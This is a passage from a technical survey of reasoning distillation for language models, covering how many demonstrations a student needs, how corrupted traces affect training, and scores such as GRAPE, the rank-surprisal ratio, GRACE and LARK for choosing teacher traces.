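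In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B student on Bespoke-Stratos, a public set of 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. Guha and colleagues report results for a 7B student trained on the same set. The table combines these scores with others on AIME 2024.

| Training set | Demonstrations | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
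| LIMO | 800 | – | 63.3 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 56.7 |
| OpenThoughts, first version | 114,000 | 29.3 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek's samples | 800,000 | 51.3 | 72.6 |
| OpenThoughts, third version | 1.2 million | 69.0 | – |

The same 17,000 traces added 40 points to the 32B student's score and nothing to the 7B student's. On other tests, the 7B student gained 7 points in science and lost 9 in coding. It needed far more examples to match the score that the 32B student reached with 800. The rows differ in more than the number of examples, because the sets contain different problems and traces, and DeepSeek's students started from other versions of the Qwen models. The 7B student scored 60.7% after training on the million examples in Guha and colleagues' second version, so the last 8 points came with only a fifth more data.

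The evidence for small sets of long traces is even weaker below 7B. When Ye and colleagues trained a 3B student on their 800 examples, it scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, or 3 correct answers in 120 attempts. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from a model specialized in mathematics, reached 28.9% with 800,000 samples. A very small student can therefore learn something from long traces, but it is unlikely to do so from the sets that work for a 32B student.

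Models of the same size can also score very differently after training on the same demonstrations. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with as many parameters as their main student but less mathematics and code in its pretraining, on the same 800 examples. It scored 9.2%, 54 points below the main student.

### Why 800 is not a teaching dimension

The figure of 800 examples describes the last stage of one student's training, not how many examples competition mathematics requires. A teaching dimension assumes a learner that starts with only a list of possible concepts, but Ye and colleagues' student started with most of the mathematics it needed. The figure also depends on the student because the same examples did very little for the older model.

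Ye and colleagues leave open whether fewer than 800 examples would be enough. Their student scored 57.5% with 400 examples and 69.6% with 2,000, a difference of fewer than four questions. They took each set from the top of their ranking, so the larger sets also included traces that the formula rated lower. To prove that a set is minimal, they would have to show that every smaller one fails. There are more than $10^{600}$ ways to choose 800 problems from their 2,125, and testing each choice takes a training run.

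The units also differ, because the student saw each example 15 times and one example could run to 16,000 tokens. Even the best of these students fails on many problems, so it has not identified a method exactly. The small number of examples also excludes a lot of earlier work, since one of the three models that wrote the solutions was DeepSeek's 32B distilled model, which was trained on 800,000 samples.

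### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues tested which parts of a reasoning trace matter for training. They took 4,618 correct long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in several ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. To test the effect of wrong answers, they used the same number of traces that had ended in a wrong answer. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

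| Demonstrations | Average score | Difference from correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 54.2 | −12.1 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 | |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | −3.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | −4.3 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | −63.6 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 | −3.3 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | −9.1 |
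| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −10.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | −12.8 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 | −16.8 |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0 | −14.3 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | −21.8 |

(Li, Cao and colleagues print 56.7 as the average before training, but their four scores average 54.2, the figure they give elsewhere.)

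Most of the loss from training on wrong answers comes from three AIME questions, so it may be noise. The loss from shuffling steps is real, because it also appears on the larger tests, where shuffling 67% of steps lowered scores on MATH-500 by 7 points and on OlympiadBench by 11. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long trace is critical and that the content of each step has little effect.

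The experiment with digits gives a reason to doubt the second half of that conclusion. If the correct digit at some position is 7 and 70% of digits are replaced at random, 7 still appears there 37% of the time, 30% because it was left unchanged and 7% by chance, while every other digit appears 7% of the time. A student that fitted these traces perfectly would still rank 7 first, and would write it whenever it picked the most probable token. If all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the student can learn nothing from them. This calculation ignores the damaged digits earlier in the text, but it explains why the student coped with 70% random digits and collapsed at 100%. The student may have averaged out the errors, which is possible only when they are random and the underlying content is correct, so it could not average out a mistake that the teacher always makes.

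Shuffling also changed the logic of the traces as well as their layout. A step in the wrong place may use a result that the trace hasn't derived yet, so the student learns to assert results without support. The student copied the disorder, and more than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. In Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, by contrast, traces from the wrong maze did no harm. Those models started from random values, while Li, Cao and colleagues' student could already reason competently, an ability that training on bad traces could damage.

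With every step deleted, the demonstrations still contained a correct solution with an explanation, yet the student performed worse after training on them than before. Ordinary short solutions from another dataset did even more damage, lowering the student's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%. Some of the harm from deletion may therefore come from training this instruction-tuned student on any short solutions, rather than from the gaps in the argument.

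Ye and colleagues' formula gives 70% of its weight to the frequency of certain words, and they found that traces with higher scores produced better students. Since removing words like "wait" made little difference here, the words in the formula probably helped mostly because they tended to appear in traces that contained real checks or were longer.

### A model's wrong solutions against people's correct ones

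These edits all started from a language model's traces. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared training on solutions written by people with training on correct and incorrect ones from Gemma-2-27B-IT, using students of 1.5B to 9B parameters. The tasks were mathematics, short Python programs (MBPP) and the CountDown number puzzle, for which no human solutions were available. The table gives the highest accuracy each student reached during training, in percent.

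| Student | Test | People's solutions | Model's wrong traces | Model's correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH-500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MATH-500 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CountDown | – | 16 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CountDown | – | 21 | 38 |
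| Qwen2.5-1.5B | CountDown | – | 18 | 34 |

Training on the model's wrong traces gave better results than training on people's correct solutions in every comparison in the table, though the difference on MATH-500 was only ten questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved little with any of the mathematics data, probably because it already solved 53% of MATH-500 and 69% of GSM8K.

One of the two explanations Chandra and colleagues offer is that a wrong answer often follows mostly good reasoning. They read ten of Gemma's traces with wrong answers and judged that six had only minor problems, while four of ten traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model miscounted two of the three cases when counting the ways to choose four courses, but still got the correct total of 9.

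Their other explanation is that the model's traces are closer to what the student would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on human-written solutions and 0.58 on the model's wrong traces. Training on the 27B model's paraphrases of the human-written solutions, instead of the originals, raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. But the paraphrases were barely easier for the student to predict, so something else about them may have helped.

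Another of their experiments shows that correctness matters even when traces are about equally close to the student. They asked the 27B model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its correct ones. Gemma-2-2B scored 23% on MATH-500 after training with no flawed traces, then 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as the flawed share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The starting loss, which measures closeness, stayed between 0.55 and 0.59. The student had scored 12% before training, so the fully flawed set made it worse.

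On GSM8K, students trained on wrong traces did slightly better than those trained on correct ones, but the two sets did not cover the same problems. The correct traces were a random sample, while the 594 wrong traces covered harder problems because they could come only from problems the teacher had failed at least once in 64 attempts. On CountDown, where the students scored near zero before training, correct traces worked roughly twice as well as wrong ones.

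### Ten examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, reduced the number of demonstrations to ten. Their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained heavily on mathematics, and its instruction-tuned version generated the traces. They trained the student on each set for 20 passes and averaged its scores over five mathematics tests.

| Ten demonstrations | Average score | Change from before training |
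|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | |
| Correct steps and answers | 64.0 | +26.2 |
| Steps with incorrect answers | 62.6 | +24.8 |
| Steps in a disrupted order | 52.4 | +14.6 |
| Text with garbled characters | 51.6 | +13.8 |
| Steps with mismatched solutions | 46.7 | +8.9 |
| Answers without steps | 8.3 | −29.5 |

Yang, Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from learning the format of a step-by-step solution. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this. Training on ten bare answers can hardly have erased the student's knowledge of mathematics, so it must have changed how the student responded. If so few examples can stop the student from writing out its steps, ten step-by-step solutions can plausibly teach it to do so. The size of the gains is less certain, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained student on one of the tests, 21.6 and 37.5. Using the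 higher score would reduce every gain in the table by about 3 points.

With ten correct examples, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on six tests rose from 24.1% to 46.9%. So a tiny set can also work for a small student when the traces are short and the student already knows the material, even though 800 long traces did not help a 3B student on AIME.

Yang, Huang and colleagues found that raising the number of examples from ten per source to 2,500 brought no further gain, and they take this as a sign that imitating a format soon stops helping. This is one of the paper's weaker conclusions. With ten examples per source, the student already averaged 65.3% on four tests where its teacher averaged 66.8%, so more data from that teacher had little to add.

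They also argue that weaker models can't learn the format from so few examples, citing DeepSeek-Math-7B, which improved only from 9.9% to 10.2%. However, its score didn't change on four of the six tests. Training on ten examples at a low learning rate may hardly have changed the model, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about what it could learn.

### New reasoning or existing habits

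Most of these results fit the view that a small set of demonstrations brings out behaviors the student already had. The students that gained most already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, and wrong answers in the demonstrations did them little harm. Li, Cao and colleagues' student did about as well when LoRA changed fewer than 5% of its parameters as it did with full fine-tuning.

They also measured how well the untrained students scored with several attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer. On OlympiadBench, students scored about as well with one attempt after training as with the best of 2 to 16 attempts before it. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored below 10% even with eight attempts, gained little from training. A student that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so training can produce a large gain just by teaching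 the student to solve regularly what it used to solve rarely.

Demonstrations can also teach procedures that the student lacks. The small transformers in the shortest-path experiments started from random weights, so they had no existing habits to bring out. A pretrained student that had solved no GlassGate requests solved most of them after training on the deletion algorithm's traces. Chandra and colleagues' CountDown students solved no problems without examples and at most 16% with four examples in the prompt, but 34% to 38% after training on correct traces. Wrong traces helped much less on CountDown than in mathematics, as one would expect if the demonstrations had to supply the method.

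It is less clear what the 7B students in the OpenThoughts comparison learned. They gained nothing on AIME 2024 from 17,000 traces and more than 50 points from 1.2 million. They may have learned new mathematics, or they may have needed that much practice to use the long reasoning style reliably.

Li, Cao and colleagues compared only total scores, so we can't tell from their results whether training made new problems solvable. A decisive experiment would have to track results on individual problems. Before training, researchers would sample the student perhaps 1,000 times on each test problem and set aside the problems it never solved. They would then train one copy on correct traces and another on traces in the same style with systematic errors in the method. If demonstrations only bring out habits, neither copy should solve many of the problems set aside. If the copy trained on correct traces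 solves them regularly and the other does not, the correct traces taught it something beyond style.

Even 1,000 failures would not prove that a problem was out of reach, because a student with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt fails all 1,000 attempts about one time in twenty. Guessing can also make a problem seem within reach when it isn't. On an AIME question, 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time. The experiment would work better with answers that are hard to guess, such as programs that must pass many tests or proofs that a computer can check.

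## Measurements that predict which demonstrations will help a student

The surest way to find the best teacher for a student is to train a copy of the student on each teacher's traces and compare the copies, but this takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues needed about seven hours on eight GPUs to fine-tune a 7B student once, so one run for each of their eleven teachers would take over 600 GPU-hours. Choosing individual traces by trial and error is infeasible, because with 33 candidate traces for each of 5,000 questions, there are more than $10^{7{,}500}$ ways to pick one trace per question.

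Several groups have therefore looked for scores that a developer can calculate before training the student. Most of these scores need only the probabilities that the untrained student assigns to the tokens of a trace. Computing these probabilities takes one pass through the network per trace, or about one GPU-hour for 5,000 long traces.

### The most probable trace

The simplest score is the probability of the trace itself. GRAPE, a method from Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, takes several responses to the same question and keeps the one that the student finds most probable. For a trace of *m* tokens, later papers implement this as the highest value of

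$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This is the student's average surprisal with the sign reversed, so GRAPE keeps the trace with the lowest loss per token at the start of training. The idea is that a student learns most easily from text close to what it already writes. GRAPE has become a common baseline. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), for example, compares it with random selection and a new method.

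Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, tested the idea on reasoning traces of more than 12,000 tokens and found that it worked when all the traces came from one teacher. They sorted QwQ-32B's traces into thirds by average probability and trained a copy of the same student on each third. The student scored 35.3% before training, 32.0% after training on the least probable third, 34.9% after training on the middle third and 38.2% after training on the most probable third.

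Just and colleagues found that the average probability a student gave to a teacher's traces did not predict which teacher would help it most. They compared DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B as teachers for a 7B and a 32B student. Both students gave the highest average probability to Qwen3-32B's traces, but they scored lowest after training on those traces and highest after training on QwQ-32B's.

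Familiar traces may teach a student little because fine-tuning on tokens it already predicts with high probability barely changes it. An extreme version of GRAPE would choose the text that the student was already most likely to generate.

### One step at a time

Just and colleagues blame the long context. After thousands of tokens from one teacher, the student can predict much of what follows from the earlier text, so a trace can become highly probable without any single step being easy to follow. Their score, first called Local Naturalness and now Local Average Log Probability, hides most of that text. A language model divides the trace into *n* steps, $s_1$ to $s_n$, and the score is

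$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t}\log p_S\big(s_i^t\mid x,\;s_{i-k},\dots,s_{i-1},\;s_i^{<t}\big)$$

Here $s_i^t$ is token *t* of step *i*, and the student is given only the question, the previous *k* steps and the earlier tokens of the current step. Each step counts equally, whatever its length. When the window covered 5% to 25% of the earlier steps, the score correctly ranked QwQ-32B first. With larger windows, it again ranked Qwen3-32B first.

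In a stronger test, Just and colleagues pooled correct traces from all three teachers, selected one per question and trained new students on them. The 32B student averaged 65.1% on seven mathematics tests with random selection, 63.2% with the GRAPE rule and 72.6% with the local score. The 7B student averaged 40.7%, 41.2% and 44.0%, in the same order. Half of the 7B student's gain over GRAPE comes from a ten-point difference on one Chinese exam. The exam's scores suggest it has 30 questions, so that difference would be three questions.

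Their explanation is that students learn reusable steps and recombine them. As evidence, they compared solutions to test problems with the training data and found a close match for most individual steps (an average similarity of 0.94) but not for whole solutions (0.76). This is weak support because short pieces of mathematical writing resemble one another in any large collection, so the gap would probably appear whatever the student had learned.

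Three teachers are also too few to validate a ranking, because a random guess picks the best one a third of the time. Yang and colleagues tested a version of the local score on a grid of eleven teachers and five students. Its average rank correlation with the students' scores was 0.51, compared with 0.49 for ordinary average surprisal. Their version averages over tokens instead of steps, so this isn't an exact replication, but a shorter context alone brought almost no improvement.

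### Rank divided by surprisal

Yang and colleagues wanted a score that rewards unfamiliar text but excludes text too strange for the student. They divide a token's rank by its surprisal, and a lower ratio is better. The table shows three invented tokens.

| Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 40 | 5.8 |

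The student would usually write the top token anyway, so training on it teaches little. The bottom token ranks so low that the student would almost never write it. The middle token has the best ratio because it is unexpected but still among the student's leading candidates. Yang and colleagues think of such tokens as part of a second style that the student saw in pretraining but seldom uses.

Averaging this ratio over a trace doesn't work, because some tokens are nearly certain. If a fourth token had rank 1 and a surprisal of one millionth, its ratio would be a million, and the average for the four tokens would jump from 3 to about 250,000. Yang and colleagues therefore weight each token's ratio by its surprisal. With rank $r_t$ and surprisal $s_t$, the weighted average simplifies to

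$$\frac{\sum_t s_t\,(r_t/s_t)}{\sum_t s_t}=\frac{\sum_t r_t}{\sum_t s_t}$$

This is the rank-surprisal ratio of the whole trace. It is 4.5 for the three tokens in the table, and the nearly certain fourth token raises it only to 4.6. Yang and colleagues also count any rank above 100 as 100, since a student is about equally unlikely to write its thousandth and its ten-thousandth choice.

The next table gives the averages for seven of the eleven teachers, with Qwen-2.5-7B as the student.

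| Teacher | Average surprisal | Average rank | Ratio | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 1.84 | 3.09 | 48.3 |
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6 |
| Phi-4 | 1.13 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 35.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7 |

GRAPE would select Magistral-Small, whose traces have the lowest surprisal but produce only a middling student. Nemotron-Super's traces are similarly predictable. In the passage "But the problem doesn't mention the height", every token after "But" is the student's top prediction. GPT-OSS-20B's traces have a clipped style that the student predicts poorly. The four words of "Check no extra trick" rank 153rd, 504th, 18th and 1,414th among the student's predictions.

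### What the correlation of 0.86 measures

The rank correlation between the ratio and the students' scores averages 0.86 across the five students. The next best measurement that Yang and colleagues tested, at 0.65, was Ye and colleagues' formula, which is based on length and words such as "verify" and doesn't depend on the student.

Some of this success comes from the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4, which produced most of the worst students and whose traces stand out on almost any measure. Without these three teachers, the average correlation in Yang and colleagues' figures is about 0.7 for the ratio and slightly below zero for average surprisal. Surprisal therefore identified only the three outliers, while the ratio also helps to rank the other eight teachers.

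The ratio is less specific to the student than its definition suggests. When Yang and colleagues calculated it with Qwen-3-14B's probabilities for all five students, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. The ratio seems to measure mostly a quality of the traces that suits all of these students.

The correlation also depends on the cap on ranks. It drops from 0.86 to 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Yang and colleagues describe the ratio as robust, citing a correlation of 0.82 with a cap of 500. They report these comparisons on the same 55 teacher-student pairs that gave 0.86, so that figure is probably somewhat optimistic. They also say they have no theory to explain why this particular ratio works.

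### Selecting traces and training again

A correlation across teachers shows that a score can rank datasets after the fact. A harder test is to use the score to build a new dataset and then train on it. Yang and colleagues did this by picking one of the 33 traces for each of the 5,000 questions. The table gives the students' average scores on four mathematics tests. For comparison, the last two rows show students trained on all of one good teacher's traces and on a combined set with one trace per question from each teacher.

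| Training traces | 14B Qwen-3 | 8B Llama-3.1 | 7B Qwen-2.5 | 4B Qwen-3 | 3B Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.2 | 22.1 | 45.7 | 53.9 | 27.9 |
| Lowest surprisal (GRAPE) | 73.4 | 23.5 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 28.9 |
| Best rated by a language model | 73.4 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 78.6 | 28.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 34.8 |
| QwQ-32B only | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
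| All teachers, 55,000 traces | 72.7 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 | 35.3 |

The ratio beat every other selection rule for all five students. Most of its advantage over random selection came from finding a good teacher, because QwQ-32B supplied between 45% and 77% of the selected traces. Selecting trace by trace scored at most 1.8 points higher than using only QwQ-32B's traces.

When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven teachers, leaving out QwQ-32B and three others, selecting by the ratio still beat random selection, by 4.0 points for Qwen-3-14B and 2.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But in the grid, both students had scored higher with traces from the best single teacher in that smaller pool. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, scored 52.0 with Qwen-3-8B's traces alone and 50.0 with the selected mixture.

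Selection can also remove data that would help a student. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13 points higher with all 55,000 traces than with the best 5,000. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama's earlier training included less reasoning, so it needed more examples. Qwen-3-14B, however, scored 5.9 points lower with the full set.

In a last test, Yang and colleagues used the ratio to choose among six teachers from only 200 traces each. The chosen teacher was Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for every student, and it was the best of the six for three of them. The other two students scored less than two points lower than they did with their best teacher. This is a good result for so little data, but Qwen-3-30B-Thinking also has the highest test score of the six teachers, so a developer who picked the strongest teacher would have made the same choice. They did not compare the ratio with that rule.

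### GRACE: the size and direction of gradients

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *In Good GRACEs*, use gradients as well as probabilities. The gradient of the loss on a trace shows which way and how strongly training on that trace would move the student's parameters. They compute this gradient for four traces on each of 512 questions, then compress each gradient to 512 numbers to make the calculation manageable.

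They build on two simpler scores. G-Norm is the average squared length of the gradients. A low value means that the student needs little change to fit the traces, which they take as a sign of a suitable teacher. G-Vendi, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2025, ignores length and measures how widely the gradients spread over different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the share of the gradients that lies along direction *j*, after scaling them all to the same length, then

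$$\text{G-Vendi}=-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\lambda_j$$

With two directions, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. A high value is meant to indicate varied data, but noise can also produce one. When an untrained 1B student was used as its own teacher, its largely random answers had the highest G-Vendi score of all, and training on them gave a student with 4% accuracy.

GRACE combines size and spread. Panigrahi and colleagues divide the questions into ten parts, calculate the shares $\lambda_j$ from nine of them, and use the gradients *h* from the tenth in

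$$\sum_j\frac{\text{average of }h_j^2}{\lambda_j+\nu/d}$$

where $h_j$ is the part of a gradient along direction *j*, *d* is the number of directions and ν is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They repeat this for each part and average the results, and a lower score is better. Suppose a gradient has a squared length of 1 and lies along a single direction. Ignoring ν, it adds 2 to the sum if half of the other gradients' weight lies in that direction, and 100 if only 1% does. A teacher scores badly if its traces pull the student hard in directions that few of its other traces share.

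Panigrahi and colleagues prove that, for one noisy training step, GRACE gives an upper limit on how much the updated parameters reveal about which question was missing from the data. A student that depends less on any single question should generalize better. Fine-tuning takes many steps, so the proof gives a reason to use GRACE but doesn't guarantee that it predicts how well the student will generalize.

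GRACE was tested with 15 teachers, each sampled at eight temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. For a 1B Llama student on GSM8K, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the student's score, compared with 0.44 for the student's starting loss and 0.11 for the teacher's accuracy. The most accurate teacher, Llama-70B-Instruct, produced a student that scored 44.5%. The teacher that GRACE ranked first produced one that scored 7.4 points higher, 0.3 points below the best student. The benefit was smaller on MATH, where a 3B student trained by GRACE's choice scored 2 points higher than one trained by the most accurate teacher, but 3.9 points lower than one trained by the best teacher.

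GRACE can also help choose the temperature. For two Qwen teachers, the best temperatures were 0.8 and 0.4, and the temperatures with the best GRACE scores were 0.9 and 0.5. G-Norm and G-Vendi tended to rise steadily with temperature, so neither could be used to identify a best temperature in the middle of the range.

Panigrahi and colleagues admit that repetition can make GRACE misleading. If a teacher repeats itself before reaching the answer, the student can predict the repeated text almost perfectly, so the gradients shrink and the score improves, although the trace teaches nothing more. They consider this rare among good teachers, but all the teachers they tested wrote short traces. In Yang and colleagues' grid, where most traces are much longer, GRACE's average correlation was 0.59, and only 0.25 for the 14B student. Long traces contain a lot of rechecking and restating, so the same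 weakness may explain the drop, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### LARK: how fast the loss falls

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, start from the speed of learning. If training moves in very small steps, the loss *L* falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. Dividing by the loss gives the relative rate,

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{L}$$

If ρ stays constant, the loss after training time *T* is $L_0e^{-\rho T}$, where $L_0$ is the starting loss. Yu and colleagues calculate ρ only for the untrained student and assume it never falls below a fixed fraction of that value during training.

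Weighting the candidate traces to make ρ as high as possible puts all the weight on one trace. Suppose two traces each have a loss of 1 and a gradient with a squared length of 4, and the gradients are at right angles. Either trace alone gives a ρ of 4. With equal weights, the combined gradient has a squared length of 2, so ρ falls to 2. In general, ρ is a quasi-convex function of the weights, so it always has a maximum at a corner, where a single trace has all the weight.

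Yu and colleagues avoid this by starting from equal weights and estimating how much ρ would change if each trace counted slightly more. A penalty keeps the final weights from straying too far from equal. For a budget of *B* traces per question, the solution keeps the *B* highest-scoring traces and weights each in proportion to its lead over the best trace left out. If the scores are 9, 7, 6 and 5 and *B* is 3, the leads over the fourth trace are 4, 2 and 1, so the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

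Calculating exact gradients for every trace would take a lot of compute, so LARK estimates their size from the student's predictions. At each position, it takes the squared distance between the student's probabilities and a perfect prediction, which gives the teacher's token a probability of 1. In a sample of 50 questions with 33 traces each, the estimate and the exact calculation ranked the same trace highest for 38% of questions, compared with 3% expected by chance.

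The estimate is largest when the student is confident in a wrong token. Yu and colleagues say this resembles the rank-surprisal ratio, but the two can disagree. Suppose a token has probability 0.1. In the first case, a single rival has the other 0.9, and in the second, nine rivals have 0.1 each. The squared distance is 1.62 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so LARK favors the first. The token's rank is 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, where all ten tokens tie, so the rank-surprisal ratio favors the second.

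Yu and colleagues tested LARK on Yang and colleagues' pool of traces. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 58.0% on four tests after training on one LARK-selected trace per question, compared with 50.9% when traces were selected by the rank-surprisal ratio and 48.4% when they were selected at random. LARK also came first for a 1.5B and a 3B student, and for all three students with three traces per question.

These figures count a problem as solved if any of five attempts is right, which makes scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, hard to interpret. With four options, random guessing would solve 76% of the questions by this measure, and every student scored lower than that. A student may therefore score higher on GPQA because it varies its answers more or because it gives an answer more often. GPQA accounts for more than half of LARK's lead over the next-best method for the 1.5B student, though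 LARK also led that method on each of the three mathematics tests.

### Each score is a partial model of the student

An optimal teacher would know how the student learns and what the student should be able to do after training. GRAPE and the rank-surprisal ratio use only the student's probabilities before training. GRACE and LARK add information about its first training steps, but none of the four uses information about the target abilities.

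GRACE penalizes large gradients and LARK rewards them. They can treat gradients in opposite ways because neither measures whether the gradients lead toward better reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' formula for step-by-step teaching, a large gradient can help if it points toward the target but does harm if it doesn't. LARK's rate measures only how quickly the student learns to predict the selected traces.

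Influence scores are meant to supply the missing direction by estimating how each trace would change the loss on a set of test problems, but they have done poorly in practice. In Yang and colleagues' grid, the scores took 32 GPU-hours to calculate instead of one, and their correlation averaged 0.11 because its sign changed from student to student. Panigrahi and colleagues also found that methods of this kind predicted student performance badly.

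The scores also describe the student only before training, and a trace that is too hard then may be ideal later. The method in *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) instead selects data to match the student's changing ability during training, which is closer to the step-by-step teacher in the theory.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, point out that other scores need complete traces from every teacher, which take a lot of compute to generate. They instead choose the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest average loss under the untrained student. They also use the first 100 to 1,000 tokens to select hard and varied questions before generating full traces. Training on 5,000 examples chosen this way matched training on 89,000 filtered mathematics examples from OpenThoughts. This result comes from the whole procedure, so it doesn't show that the teacher rule works.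 A similar rule failed when Just and colleagues compared whole traces.

### Rival tests of the same scores

Each group compared its own score with earlier ones, so the fairest evidence on a score comes from later papers by other groups. Three of the studies retrained a 7B Qwen2.5 student on one selected trace per question. The table shows the student's gain over training on randomly selected traces, in percentage points.

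| Score | Just and colleagues' test | Yang and colleagues' test | Yu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | +0.5 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Local Naturalness | +3.3 | – | +1.1 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | – | +7.5 | +2.4 |
| LARK | – | – | +9.6 |

The newest score performs best in every study, but both scores that a later group retested lost about two thirds of their original advantage. For Yu and colleagues' 1.5B student, the rank-surprisal ratio did no better than random selection. Some change is natural because the studies used different tests and training settings, but LARK's gain may also shrink when another group tests it.

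Nearly all the evidence is from mathematics. Just and colleagues also report gains in science and coding, and Panigrahi and colleagues ran a small test on ARC, a set of school science questions. Selecting by GRACE still led to a better teacher on ARC than selecting by any other score, but some teachers with very bad GRACE scores also produced strong students. Yang and colleagues' students improved on GPQA after training on selected traces that were all about mathematics. They have not yet tried their ratio on traces about code or common-sense reasoning.

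The most serious conflict is about which teachers are good. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each teacher's traces separately and tested it on AMC problems. The GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were among the best teachers, and their students scored above 65%, while the students of Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super scored below 55%. In Yang and colleagues' grid, with the same student and the same pool of traces, the GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 were the three worst teachers.

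The training settings may be responsible. Yu and colleagues trained for five passes, half as many as Yang and colleagues, and at half the learning rate. Their students were much weaker. With randomly selected traces, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 65% of MATH-500 in at least one of five attempts, whereas Yang and colleagues' version averaged 83% on single attempts. Yu and colleagues also list a penalty on repeated tokens among their test settings, which could hurt students that write long traces. Short training favors traces that a student can learn quickly, including the short ones from GPT-OSS and Phi-4, and LARK selects for that property. A developer should therefore check any of these scores on a few teachers before using it, with the training schedule and test settings they plan to use.

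## Rewriting demonstrations for a particular student

Predictive scores can only help choose among traces that a teacher has already written. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) distinguishes correct traces, which lead to the right answer, from reachable ones, in which the student could plausibly have written every step itself. No selection rule can yield a trace that is both correct and reachable if no teacher has written one.

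Several groups have therefore changed the demonstrations by mixing styles, shortening traces, replacing individual tokens or training a model to write for the student. Most report better results than with a strong teacher's unedited traces. A harder test would also require the student to beat its pre-distillation baseline, and the students being compared to have had a similar amount of training.

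### Mixing long and short traces

The simplest method, Mix Distillation, leaves each trace as it is and changes only the mix of traces in the training set. Li and colleagues' Mix-Long version uses one long trace for every four short ones. Mix-Large uses one trace from a large teacher for every four from a small teacher. The student trains mostly on traces close to its own style but also sees some in the harder style. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

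| Student | Long | Short | Mix-Long | Large teacher | Small teacher | Mix-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 39.7 | 39.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Both students did better with each mixture than with either of its components alone. On MATH, the largest test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.7% with Mix-Long, 61.0% with short traces alone and 56.2% with long traces alone. Its responses averaged 1,249 tokens after training on Mix-Long, about a third of their average length after training on long traces alone.

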